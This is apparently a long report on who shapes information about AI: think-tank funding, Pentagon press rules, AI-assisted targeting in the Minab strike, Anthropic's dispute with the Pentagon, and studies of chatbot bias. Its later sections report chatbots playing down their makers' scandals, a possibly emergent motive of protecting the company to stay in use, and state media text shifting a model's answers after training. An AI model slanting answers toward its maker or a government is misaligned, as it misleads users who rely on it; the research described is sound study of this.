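Technology companies fund fellows too. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to pay six AI staffers in Congress through a nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Routing the money through a scientific society puts some distance between the companies and the staffers, much as Horizon does for its philanthropic donors.

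These programmes have grown. Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni in mid-2026 and offered placements of up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress, another fellowship, has placed 123 people in ten years and hoped to add 20 in 2026, according to its *Meet the Fellows* page.

Even people close to these programmes would prefer Congress to hire its own experts. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues for in-house expertise that would reduce reliance on industry briefings and fellows. Transformer published this argument even though it gets most of its money from the foundation that started Horizon.

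### How think tanks answer

When asked about their funders' influence, think tanks usually reply first that their rules protect them from it. RAND says strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET claims "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations. Such rules could well prevent a donor from rewriting a conclusion. They have less effect on the choice of subject, because a centre that gets almost all its money from one foundation has to propose work that the foundation will want to support.

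Think tanks also point out that their money comes from many places. CNAS, which takes no institutional positions, has received funds from contractors, the Pentagon, a foreign government and Open Philanthropy. Losing any one of these donors would hurt less than losing a sole funder. One analyst interviewed by Egeland and Pelopidas thought that having several donors increased intellectual freedom, but another said that pleasing them all reduced an argument to a banal consensus.

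The best reply to the charge that funders buy experts' opinions is that the experts held those opinions before the money arrived. Matheny and Alstott were committed to reducing catastrophic risk well before RAND's 2023 grants, and it would be odd to accuse a foundation of buying views it had shared with them from the start. This clears the individuals, but funding people who already agree is also a way of filtering which views get support. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a critical report on CNAS, told Responsible Statecraft that "censorship becomes largely unnecessary when you only hire people who agree" (*New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*).

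Human Rights Watch told The Intercept that it takes no money from governments, because it reports on them, and would not want any from makers of the weapons it campaigns against, including "killer robots". That protects it from those donors' influence, though its supporters presumably expect it to keep campaigning.

### What witnesses must tell Congress

The House of Representatives has a "Truth in Testimony" rule for witnesses from outside government. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* sets out what they must include with their written statement:

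- a curriculum vitae
- any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that the witness or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing, with amounts and sources
- whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject

The committee should publish all this at least 24 hours before the hearing if practicable, and no later than a day after it.

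Suppose the analyst who recommended targeting software testifies about military AI for her think tank, which has a $600,000 Pentagon grant for the research, $300,000 from a company that makes the software and $2 million from a foundation concerned about AI. She must report the Pentagon grant. She need not mention the company or the foundation unless she also serves one of them, for example as an adviser. If the hearing is about AI in schools, she can probably leave out the Pentagon grant too.

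The House disclosure rule is therefore strictest about government funding and requires witnesses to disclose almost nothing about the private money that matters most in AI policy. When Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution testified on the future of AI in September 2025, her written statement (Turner Lee, 2025) described Brookings as committed to "evidence-based, nonpartisan research". The House didn't require her to list the corporations or foundations that support Brookings.

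The House added the question about fiduciaries in January 2021 because witnesses were avoiding disclosure by saying they spoke only for themselves. Sludge's *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* (2021) gives the example of Flournoy, who was by then on the board of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Responsible Statecraft (2021), reporting the change, noted that withholding information from a committee is a federal crime.

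Witnesses have considerable freedom to decide what "relates" to a hearing. At a May 2019 hearing on China's influence in Europe, three of the four witnesses came from think tanks funded by European countries with an apparent interest in the subject, and only two disclosed it, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that Atlantic Council witnesses had reported no federal grants on their disclosure forms, although the council's annual report named six US government offices as major donors, including every branch of the military. Those witnesses may have believed that none of the money concerned their topic, and a committee cannot easily check this from the forms.

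The rule does not apply in the Senate, where Alstott testified about AI's dangers in September 2023. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is unusually direct evidence that expert testimony affected a legislator, although Romney's wording suggests that he was already frightened.

The proposed Think Tank Transparency Act would make think tanks disclose their foreign government donors. It would have required CNAS to disclose the UAE's payment, but contractors, AI companies and foundations could still donate without disclosure.

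## How governments manage news about military AI

A congressional committee that doubts a think tank's report on targeting software can ask another think tank, but only the ministry that carried out last month's air strikes can tell it which buildings the software picked. Defence ministries manage what others report about such facts in five main ways. Suppose, for example, that an army uses AI to help choose 300 targets, and 12 of the strikes hit the wrong building.

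- Classification can hide the 12 errors, the software's test results and the time officers spent checking each target. It also protects methods that an enemy could exploit, so outsiders can't easily tell a military secret from an embarrassing one.
- Control of access determines which reporters get to meet the officers who know about the errors.
- In a selective briefing, officials can tell invited reporters about the 288 hits, or only about how quickly the software found them. The US Missile Defense Agency did something similar when it cited a perfect decade of tests and left out the earlier failures.
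- The ministry's own videos can show the most impressive strikes, and no reporter gets to ask about the others.
- The company that made the software may know its weaknesses, and a ministry can discourage it from discussing them by threatening its contracts.

### The Pentagon's rules for press passes

In September 2025 the US Department of Defense set new conditions for reporters' passes to the Pentagon. News organisations had to pledge not to gather information, even if unclassified, unless officials had formally authorised its release, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026). Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that challenged the policy for The New York Times, writes that officials could revoke a pass if they judged a reporter a "safety or security risk", and could base that judgement on her work with unapproved information.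 A reporter could therefore have lost her pass for asking a colonel how often the army's targeting software was wrong.

The department called the rules "common sense" measures to stop classified information from spreading, according to Middle Tennessee State University. But the rules went beyond classified material. A rule limited to that material would have dealt with the danger of leaks, such as news of a planned strike that could get soldiers killed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), which supported the Times in court, objected in *Federal judge* (2026) that officials had "standardless discretion" to punish lawful reporting.

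Nearly the whole press corps handed in its badges that October instead of signing the Pentagon's press access policy. Fox News and Newsmax also refused to sign, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's restrictive press access policy* (2026), so hostility to the administration doesn't explain the walkout.

By December the department had admitted more than 70 independent journalists, bloggers and influencers who had signed. Nearly 20 officials gave about two dozen of them some 150 individual interviews in one week, according to an official article by Vergun (2025), *This Week in DOW*. Meanwhile, experienced defence reporters couldn't get their calls answered, according to a November article in Columbia Journalism Review, *Yes! You There in the Front, in the Red Hat!* (2025).

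The Department of War (2025) limited attendance at its briefing on 2 December to "invited press only", though anyone could watch online. The Intercept (2025) reported that the press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said "legacy media chose to self-deport from this building". The invited newcomers still asked some pointed questions as well as soft ones, according to The Journal's *Some friendly, some on-the-news questions at first briefing*.

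The department's weekly video promoted "drone dominance", a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Vergun's summary of the video gives production goals and costs but no figures on how often such drones hit their targets. One interviewee in an Air Force Times article on Ukrainian drone makers said automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage.

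Judge Paul Friedman ruled on 20 March 2026 that the press policy violated the First Amendment and was too vague to be lawful. He found that its purpose was partly "to weed out disfavored journalists", and he ordered the department to restore the passes of seven Times reporters. Three days later the department announced that it was closing the corridor where reporters had worked for decades (Cooper, 2026, *Pentagon will remove media offices*). It also required reporters to have an official escort inside the building. On 9 April Friedman ruled that the new restrictions violated his order.

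The department has had more success defending the escorts. An appeals panel allowed them on 27 April, citing national security. *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 1 July that another ruling had found them probably unconstitutional. Two weeks later, an appeals panel overturned that decision by two votes to one. *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) quoted the Times as calling this an interim decision. Escorts may restrict reporting nearly as much as the pledge did, because an officer who wants to talk about a failed AI test is unlikely to do so with an escort present.

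In September, the White House also tried to withdraw press passes from CNN, MS NOW and Politico, but a judge temporarily stopped it. Government lawyers cited national security, while Trump complained about "bad stories", according to Roberts (2026), *In ‘Fake News’ Ban Hearing, Trump Is His Own DOJ’s Worst Enemy*.

### Fast targeting and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps officers find and rank targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that the US military confirmed it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions.

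A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that on each, because many work at once and may have prepared targets weeks earlier. If each target needed half an hour of checking, 21 people working around the clock could have checked all thousand in a day. But the public can't tell from a claim about speed whether anyone checked that the intelligence was up to date.

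On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school shares a block with buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps navy, which are a lawful target, according to Just Security. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, attributed the strike to the United States and found grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children.

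*US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data*, in The Times of Israel, quotes the Pentagon's early response that "the incident is under investigation". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iranian forces launched attacks from schools and hospitals, but his office offered no further evidence when asked, Newser reported. His allegation drew attention to Iran's conduct and did not explain how the school became a target.

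The site, the deaths and the existence of a Pentagon inquiry are well established. Almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials:

- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. It cited a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, who confirmed that the initial inquiry pointed to the US military. The New York Times had reported the same day that the mistake might have come from outdated targeting data.
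- In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

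These accounts are consistent, because software could recommend a building that its database still listed as part of a naval base and also flag the entry as old. But the newsrooms may have shared some sources, and an official who blames the database may be protecting the commander who approved the strike. Readers can't judge the sources' motives without knowing who they are.

The role of AI is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The software may have improved considerably since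 then. The reported error at Minab concerned what a building was used for, and a system could still have made it even if it recognised every object perfectly.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this claim while the Pentagon keeps its findings secret. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. It is plausible that he didn't know, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude.

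The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he also believed a human had made the final decision about the school. That would address fears about autonomous weapons, but AI could still have contributed to the mistake, because an officer can approve an outdated entry on a screen in good faith.

The inquiry began in March, and its findings reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, in April. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures going back years and several layers of possible mistakes, according to Egypt Independent. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the department couldn't publish interim findings. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according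 to Newsweek. By then, Hegseth had reportedly met Michael Bay about a film on a successful rescue in the same war.

After the strike, the department announced a new initiative on AI agents, The Decoder reported. Some targeting experts think more automation would help. For example, a program that compared the target list with Google Maps could flag a school for a person to check.

The Times published its account of the preliminary inquiry on 11 March, nine days before Friedman ordered the Pentagon to restore the newspaper's press passes. The press rules therefore didn't stop the most damaging story of the war's early weeks. They may have made such stories harder to get and verify, but nobody can count the stories that reporters missed.

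### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The day before the war began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, so the military could keep using Claude in Iran while its leaders denounced the company that made it.

Most of what is known about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes from a case Anthropic brought in San Francisco, particularly the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

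At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that it was essential.

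In public, Amodei then argued about what AI could safely do, while Trump and Hegseth argued about who commands the armed forces. On 26 February Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what AI could "safely and reliably do". The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

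Amodei was harsher in a memo to his staff, which leaked in early March. He called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater", and said his own company had been treated as it was partly because it had not supported Trump.

The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Judge Rita Lin compared the memo's claims with the evidence.

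| The department's claim | What the court record contains |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The department later argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | Michael cited a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call them for exceptions to its limits. |
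| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude in an operation | An unnamed executive made a comment to another supplier. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. |
| Anthropic had become a hostile company and an unacceptable threat | Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." |

Michael also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government was punishing the company for its speech. She ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation, but that the department could still choose another supplier. Her technical findings rest largely on statements by Anthropic staff, though the government had a chance to rebut them and didn't.

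A month later, the department won a separate case in Washington over a second designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Two of the three appeals judges held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

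The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they give the public conflicting official answers about whether Anthropic was a danger. The September ruling supports the department's restrictions on Claude in its own systems and in contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The government has also acted inconsistently. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

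The dispute may affect what other suppliers are willing to say in public. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about AI. The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objected that the September ruling widened what can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. These are predictions from people with an interest in the outcome, and Anthropic itself kept speaking publicly. A smaller company that depends on one defence contract would have more reason to keep quiet about what its software can't do.

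### Israel's accounts of its targeting software

Israeli officers have described the same kind of military AI very differently to different audiences. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They told him that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike.

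The Israeli military told The Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". But The Guardian then reported on a video of a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, eight months before the war in Gaza. The speaker, the head of data science and AI at Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, explained how machine learning could be used to find members of an armed group based on those already known. He said that the military had used the technique in Gaza in 2021.

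The lecture doesn't confirm the figures of 37,000 people or 20 seconds, which still depend on the six officers' accounts. The military could also argue that software that suggests names to an analyst doesn't itself "identify" anyone, and the lecturer had stressed that people make the decisions. Even so, the military's denial would have left most readers believing that it had no such technology, although one of its officers had proudly described it to a university audience the year before.

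## How chatbots describe the companies that made them

People can ask Claude whether Anthropic or the Pentagon was right about Claude, but Anthropic has a stake in the answer and built the system that produces it. An AI company chooses its chatbot's training data, its training methods and the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, which gives it more power over what the chatbot says than the Pentagon has over the content of a film.

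A small bias can also reach many people. If a chatbot answered a million questions a month about its maker and left out an unfavourable fact in one answer out of 20, it would give 50,000 overly favourable answers a month, in private conversations that no journalist or competitor sees. But chatbots are easier to test than films, because a researcher can put the same question to several companies' models repeatedly.

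### Finke and Casper's experiment

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether chatbots play down their makers' controversies. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which made it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results. They used 21 models, three each from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers collected two years of stories from The New York Times and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the stories for relevance, controversy and possible damage to a company's reputation, and the researchers kept the most damaging ones, with one story per event. Four experts on AI policy and journalism suggested 17 stories that the search had missed. The researchers also added 15 about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had received little coverage. The final set contained 206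 negative stories whose full text they could get.

The questions the models answered about these stories came from 25 prompt templates. One was just a request for a summary. Others were questions about whether the author was trustworthy, whether the user should cancel a subscription, or how regulators should respond. For each model, half the questions were about its own maker and the rest were about the other companies.

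AI models also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers that were kinder to the company. On the subscription question, for example, advice to boycott the company scored 1 for content and advice against a boycott scored 5. Finke and Casper averaged the three scores.

### Removing general tone and the severity of the story

These averages can't show favouritism on their own. In an invented example, Alder's scandals are about slow refunds, while Birch's are about leaked medical records.

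| | Stories about Alder | Stories about Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's chatbot | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Birch's chatbot | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Alder's chatbot scores one point higher on stories about Alder than on stories about Birch. Birch's chatbot also scores 0.6 points higher on the Alder stories, presumably because slow refunds are less serious, which leaves a difference of 0.4 points. On the Alder stories alone, Alder's chatbot scores one point higher than Birch's. It also scores 0.6 points higher than Birch's on the Birch stories, so most of that gap comes from its more favorable general tone, and the remaining difference is again 0.4 points.

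The 0.4 could mean that Alder's chatbot favours Alder, that Birch's favours Birch, or some of both. Two companies aren't enough to tell, which is one reason to test seven. Finke and Casper's statistical model treats every score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + template + partiality × (½ or −½) + error

The multiplier is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ otherwise. Partiality is therefore the difference between a model's stories about its maker and its stories about other companies, after accounting for the other terms.

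To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers fitted the model without the partiality term, shuffled the leftover errors a million times among comparable answers, and re-estimated partiality each time. They then made the test stricter to account for testing seven companies.

A dispute about another study shows why the adjustment matters. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic. A reader replied to *Value leakage*, the post announcing the paper, that Google's Gemini showed most of the same difference. Much of Claude's apparent loyalty to Anthropic may therefore have been a view of the company that other companies' models shared.

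### Four companies' models favoured their makers

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper found strong evidence of favouritism in the models of the top four companies. If those models had no such bias, results this large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. They found no evidence of favouritism in the other three companies' models.

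xAI's estimate of about 0.15 doesn't mean that 15% of Grok's answers were biased. An estimate of 1 would require the kindest possible score on every story about xAI and the harshest on every story about anyone else. The scores span four points, so 0.15 is a tilt of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. OpenAI's tilt is about 0.14 points. Finke and Casper argue that 15% understates the effect, because a chatbot anywhere near 1 would be too obviously biased to use.

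In one of Finke and Casper's examples, a user shared a blog post about Grok checking Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and asked how they should change their behaviour towards xAI. Grok 4.3 answered "No changes needed" and credited xAI for its openness and speed. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable to xAI.

They also report that the newest and most capable models were the least partial at all four companies. The pattern is clear only for DeepSeek and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.031, against 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o, and Grok 4.3 tied with another xAI model at 0.130.

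### How well the finding holds up

An AI judge might score answers about its own maker too generously. Finke and Casper tested for this with the same statistical method and found no significant effect for any company. They also didn't tell the judges which model had written each answer. This matters because researchers at the University of Zurich found that AI judges were biased only when told a text's source. A judge might still recognise its own writing, and *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* showed that some models do and score it higher. But that should raise a model's scores on stories about every company, so it shouldn't look like partiality towards its maker.

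The choice of stories is a bigger weakness. About 15 stories concerned DeepSeek and about a dozen Alibaba, so a few unusual ones could shift either result. The confidence intervals for these two companies are probably too narrow, because the shuffling treats several answers about one story as separate evidence. Gemini also helped choose the stories about Google, and if it left out the company's worst scandals, Google's models had less to play down.

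Six of the 25 templates included an instruction to commit to one position. All the models received the same instructions, so this can't explain why some favoured their makers, but it may have made the tilt larger than in ordinary use. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) describes a study of the 2026 midterms with the same problem. When researchers demanded a single name, an OpenAI model recommended the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok recommended the Republican in 92%. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its API, the connection for software developers, and that this doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see. Finke and Casper also used an API.

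A company's models might have more information about that company. Finke and Casper adjusted for whether each article came out before or after a model's training data ended, and the results barely changed. Anthropic's estimate, for example, fell from 0.047 to 0.045. However, this check covers only dates, and a company may also train its models on more of its own explanations and rebuttals, some of which will be correct. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models gave answers containing doubts about the article 22% of the time when it was about Anthropic and 9% of the time when it was about other companies. Some of those doubts may have been justified.

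Claude was also the only chatbot that sometimes told users which company had made it and advised them to be sceptical for that reason. In one case it cited its conflict of interest and refused to say whether to boycott Anthropic.

The method can't detect a bias that all the models share. If every chatbot favoured every AI company equally, all seven estimates would be zero. There is some evidence that models favour the AI industry as a whole. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries from job descriptions. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimates by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the study's matched pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

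### Deliberate, accidental or emergent

Finke and Casper can't tell why the models favour their makers, but they offer three explanations, each of which could be partly true. A company may have deliberately trained or instructed its model to protect the company's reputation. It may have introduced the bias by accident, for example by training on employees' writing, which probably speaks well of their employer. Or the bias may have emerged without any training aimed at it, because protecting the company helps keep the model in use.

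Some evidence suggests that deliberate influence is possible. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be careful that its own actions don't harm the company's reputation, but it also says that Claude shouldn't privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. Somebody at xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it would ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* counts this as one of two "lone wolf" changes to Grok's instructions. Neither example shows that a company told its model to play down bad news.

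*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) suggests that at least one kind of favouritism is not deliberately designed. In an experiment, GPT-4o matched "GPT" or a rival's name with good and bad words. On the ChatGPT website, at least 90% of its choices favoured GPT. Through the API, where no instruction identified the model, the figure was close to the 50% expected by chance. It rose above 90% again when a single line told the model that it was ChatGPT.

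When the instructions falsely identified GPT-4o as a rival model, it favoured that model and its maker. This happened even when the model and company were invented, so it could not have been trained to favour them. The preference was weaker in realistic tasks, such as rating job candidates who had praised one chatbot or another. But *The Quiet Bundling* found that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not rate their own company's code more favourably.

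Lehr and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google when its instructions told it that it was Gemini, but the same model showed no partiality in Finke and Casper's test. If that test didn't include such an instruction, its result may not hold in the Gemini app.

Rerunning the 206 stories after giving the chatbots false identities would help separate the explanations. If Grok was lenient toward Anthropic after being told it was Claude, the cause would be its assigned identity. If it was still lenient toward xAI, the cause would more likely be something it had learned about xAI in training. Companies could also compare a model before and after each stage of training to find where the bias first appears. Proving intent would still require internal documents or testimony from employees.

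### State influence on chatbots

Governments can influence chatbots by regulating the companies that make them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also gave some false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

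Chinese training data could explain some of this, since censors have removed a lot from the Chinese web. But the gap between Chinese and American models, which shrank on less sensitive topics, was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts to the same model. ChatGLM, which refused least, was a version released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that the evidence doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

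Users can at least see when a chatbot refuses to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but critical material in its written reasoning could disappear from the final answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carries over to other models trained on its output, which suggests it comes from training and not just from a filter on the company's website. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) reports that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refuse many questions about Russian-born figures.

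A government can also affect chatbots it doesn't regulate by filling the web with its own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of a public training dataset for long passages that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

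They then further trained Llama 2, an open American model, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news about the same subjects had a smaller effect. Across 37 countries, commercial chatbots described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This last result is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows how it could come about.

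American chatbots can also be more cautious about criticising authoritarian rulers. Fortune (2026) reported a study by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created, in which Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Trump and King Charles but declined to do the same for the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia or the king of Thailand. However, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when NPR and NewsGuard tested them.

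### Answers about AI risk and military AI

The closest evidence on AI risk comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who had answered the same question disagreed far more: nine-tenths of them answered between 0% and 70%. Someone who consults several chatbots could therefore conclude that experts mostly agree.

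Kauk suggests the models are probably echoing published surveys and other human writing. Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, though one would expect the reverse if American companies were exaggerating the danger through their chatbots. But Kauk grouped the models by country, not by company, so the study can't show whether a chatbot's answer matches its maker's position on regulation.

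No published study appears to have tested how chatbots describe military AI, or whether they describe it more favorably when their makers sell to armed forces. The closest study is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines the decisions models make in a simulated military crisis. A model could choose lawful targets in that simulation and still give a misleading account of the strike on the school in Minab.

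## Whether films and messages change opinions about AI

A film with an awkward scene removed, or a chatbot that plays down its maker's scandals, affects public opinion only if people end up believing something they otherwise wouldn't. The easiest evidence to collect is a survey comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't, but this can't show on its own whether films changed anyone's views. Suppose 70% of keen viewers oppose autonomous weapons, against 50% of everyone else. The films may have alarmed the keen viewers, but people who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong, or keen viewers may follow technology news more closely and have picked up their worries there. The results also conflict, with frequent viewers warier of robots in some surveys and keener on AI in others.

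An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who sees what. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which volunteers watch a film about a murderous robot and which watch a romantic comedy, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences. Any difference in their answers afterwards is probably due to the film. The drawback is that watching one film in a laboratory is very different from watching many films over twenty years.

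### Science fiction and the phrase "killer robots"

Defenders of autonomous weapons often suggest that people oppose them because of films like *The Terminator*. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this idea on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results for the website Good Authority.

The survey called the weapons "killer robots" for some respondents and not for others. Before giving any opinion on the weapons, half the sample also went through a list of hit films and series, several of them featuring killer robots, and said which they had seen. The other half saw the list afterwards. If robot films make people oppose the weapons, being reminded of the films first should have increased opposition.

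Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample. An effect appeared only among the people who had seen the most science fiction. They were more opposed than other respondents, and even more opposed if they had gone through the list first.

The keen viewers' greater opposition is only a correlation, because they weren't randomly assigned to watch science fiction. They were randomly assigned to see the list first or later, so the reminder probably had some effect on them, but there can't have been many of them. If a tenth of the sample counted as keen viewers, the comparison rests on about 50 people in each group. The experiment also tested whether a reminder of robot films changes opinions, which is a weaker treatment than showing people a film.

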